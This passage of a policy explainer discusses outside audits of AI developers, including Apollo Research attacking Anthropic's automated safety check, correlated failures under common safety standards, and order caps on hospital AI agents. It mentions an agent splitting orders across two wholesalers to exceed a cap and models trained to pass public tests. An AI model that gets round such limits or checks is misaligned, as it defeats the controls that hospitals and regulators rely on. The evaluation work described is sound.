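Outside audits have advanced less evenly. The Code of Practice requires providers to give independent evaluators access, with exceptions, and some developers hire outsiders to test their products. Such tests can lead to improvements. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%, and it also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. But a test that a developer commissions isn't a full audit, in which an outsider judges whether the model is safe enough to release.

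### When measures work against each other

Uniform safety standards can undermine the benefit of having several suppliers. Suppose a hospital's main model and its backup each fail in 1% of weeks, independently. They fail together in 0.01% of weeks, or about once in 190 years. A common standard then leads both developers to use the same safety data and methods. Each model's failure rate falls to 0.5%, but half of the remaining failures affect both models.

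| | Separate methods | Common standard |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 1% of weeks | 0.5% of weeks |
| Both models fail together | 0.01% of weeks | About 0.25% of weeks |

The standard makes a hospital with one model twice as safe, but a hospital with a backup loses both models 25 times as often, about once every eight years. Real models already share many errors, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

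The conflict is mostly about how developers meet a standard. A rule that every order must state its unit makes it easier to change suppliers without requiring the models to be alike. A single public set of test notices is riskier, because every developer may train its model to pass the test and neglect whatever the test leaves out. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting the required result, leaving the method to developers and keeping some test notices secret.

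A second wholesaler weakens the order cap, because an agent can order 44 units in total if each wholesaler accepts up to 22 from every hospital. The wholesalers could prevent this by sharing their order books, but the same information could help them keep prices high. A health authority could instead hold the combined totals and tell each wholesaler only whether a hospital has reached its limit.
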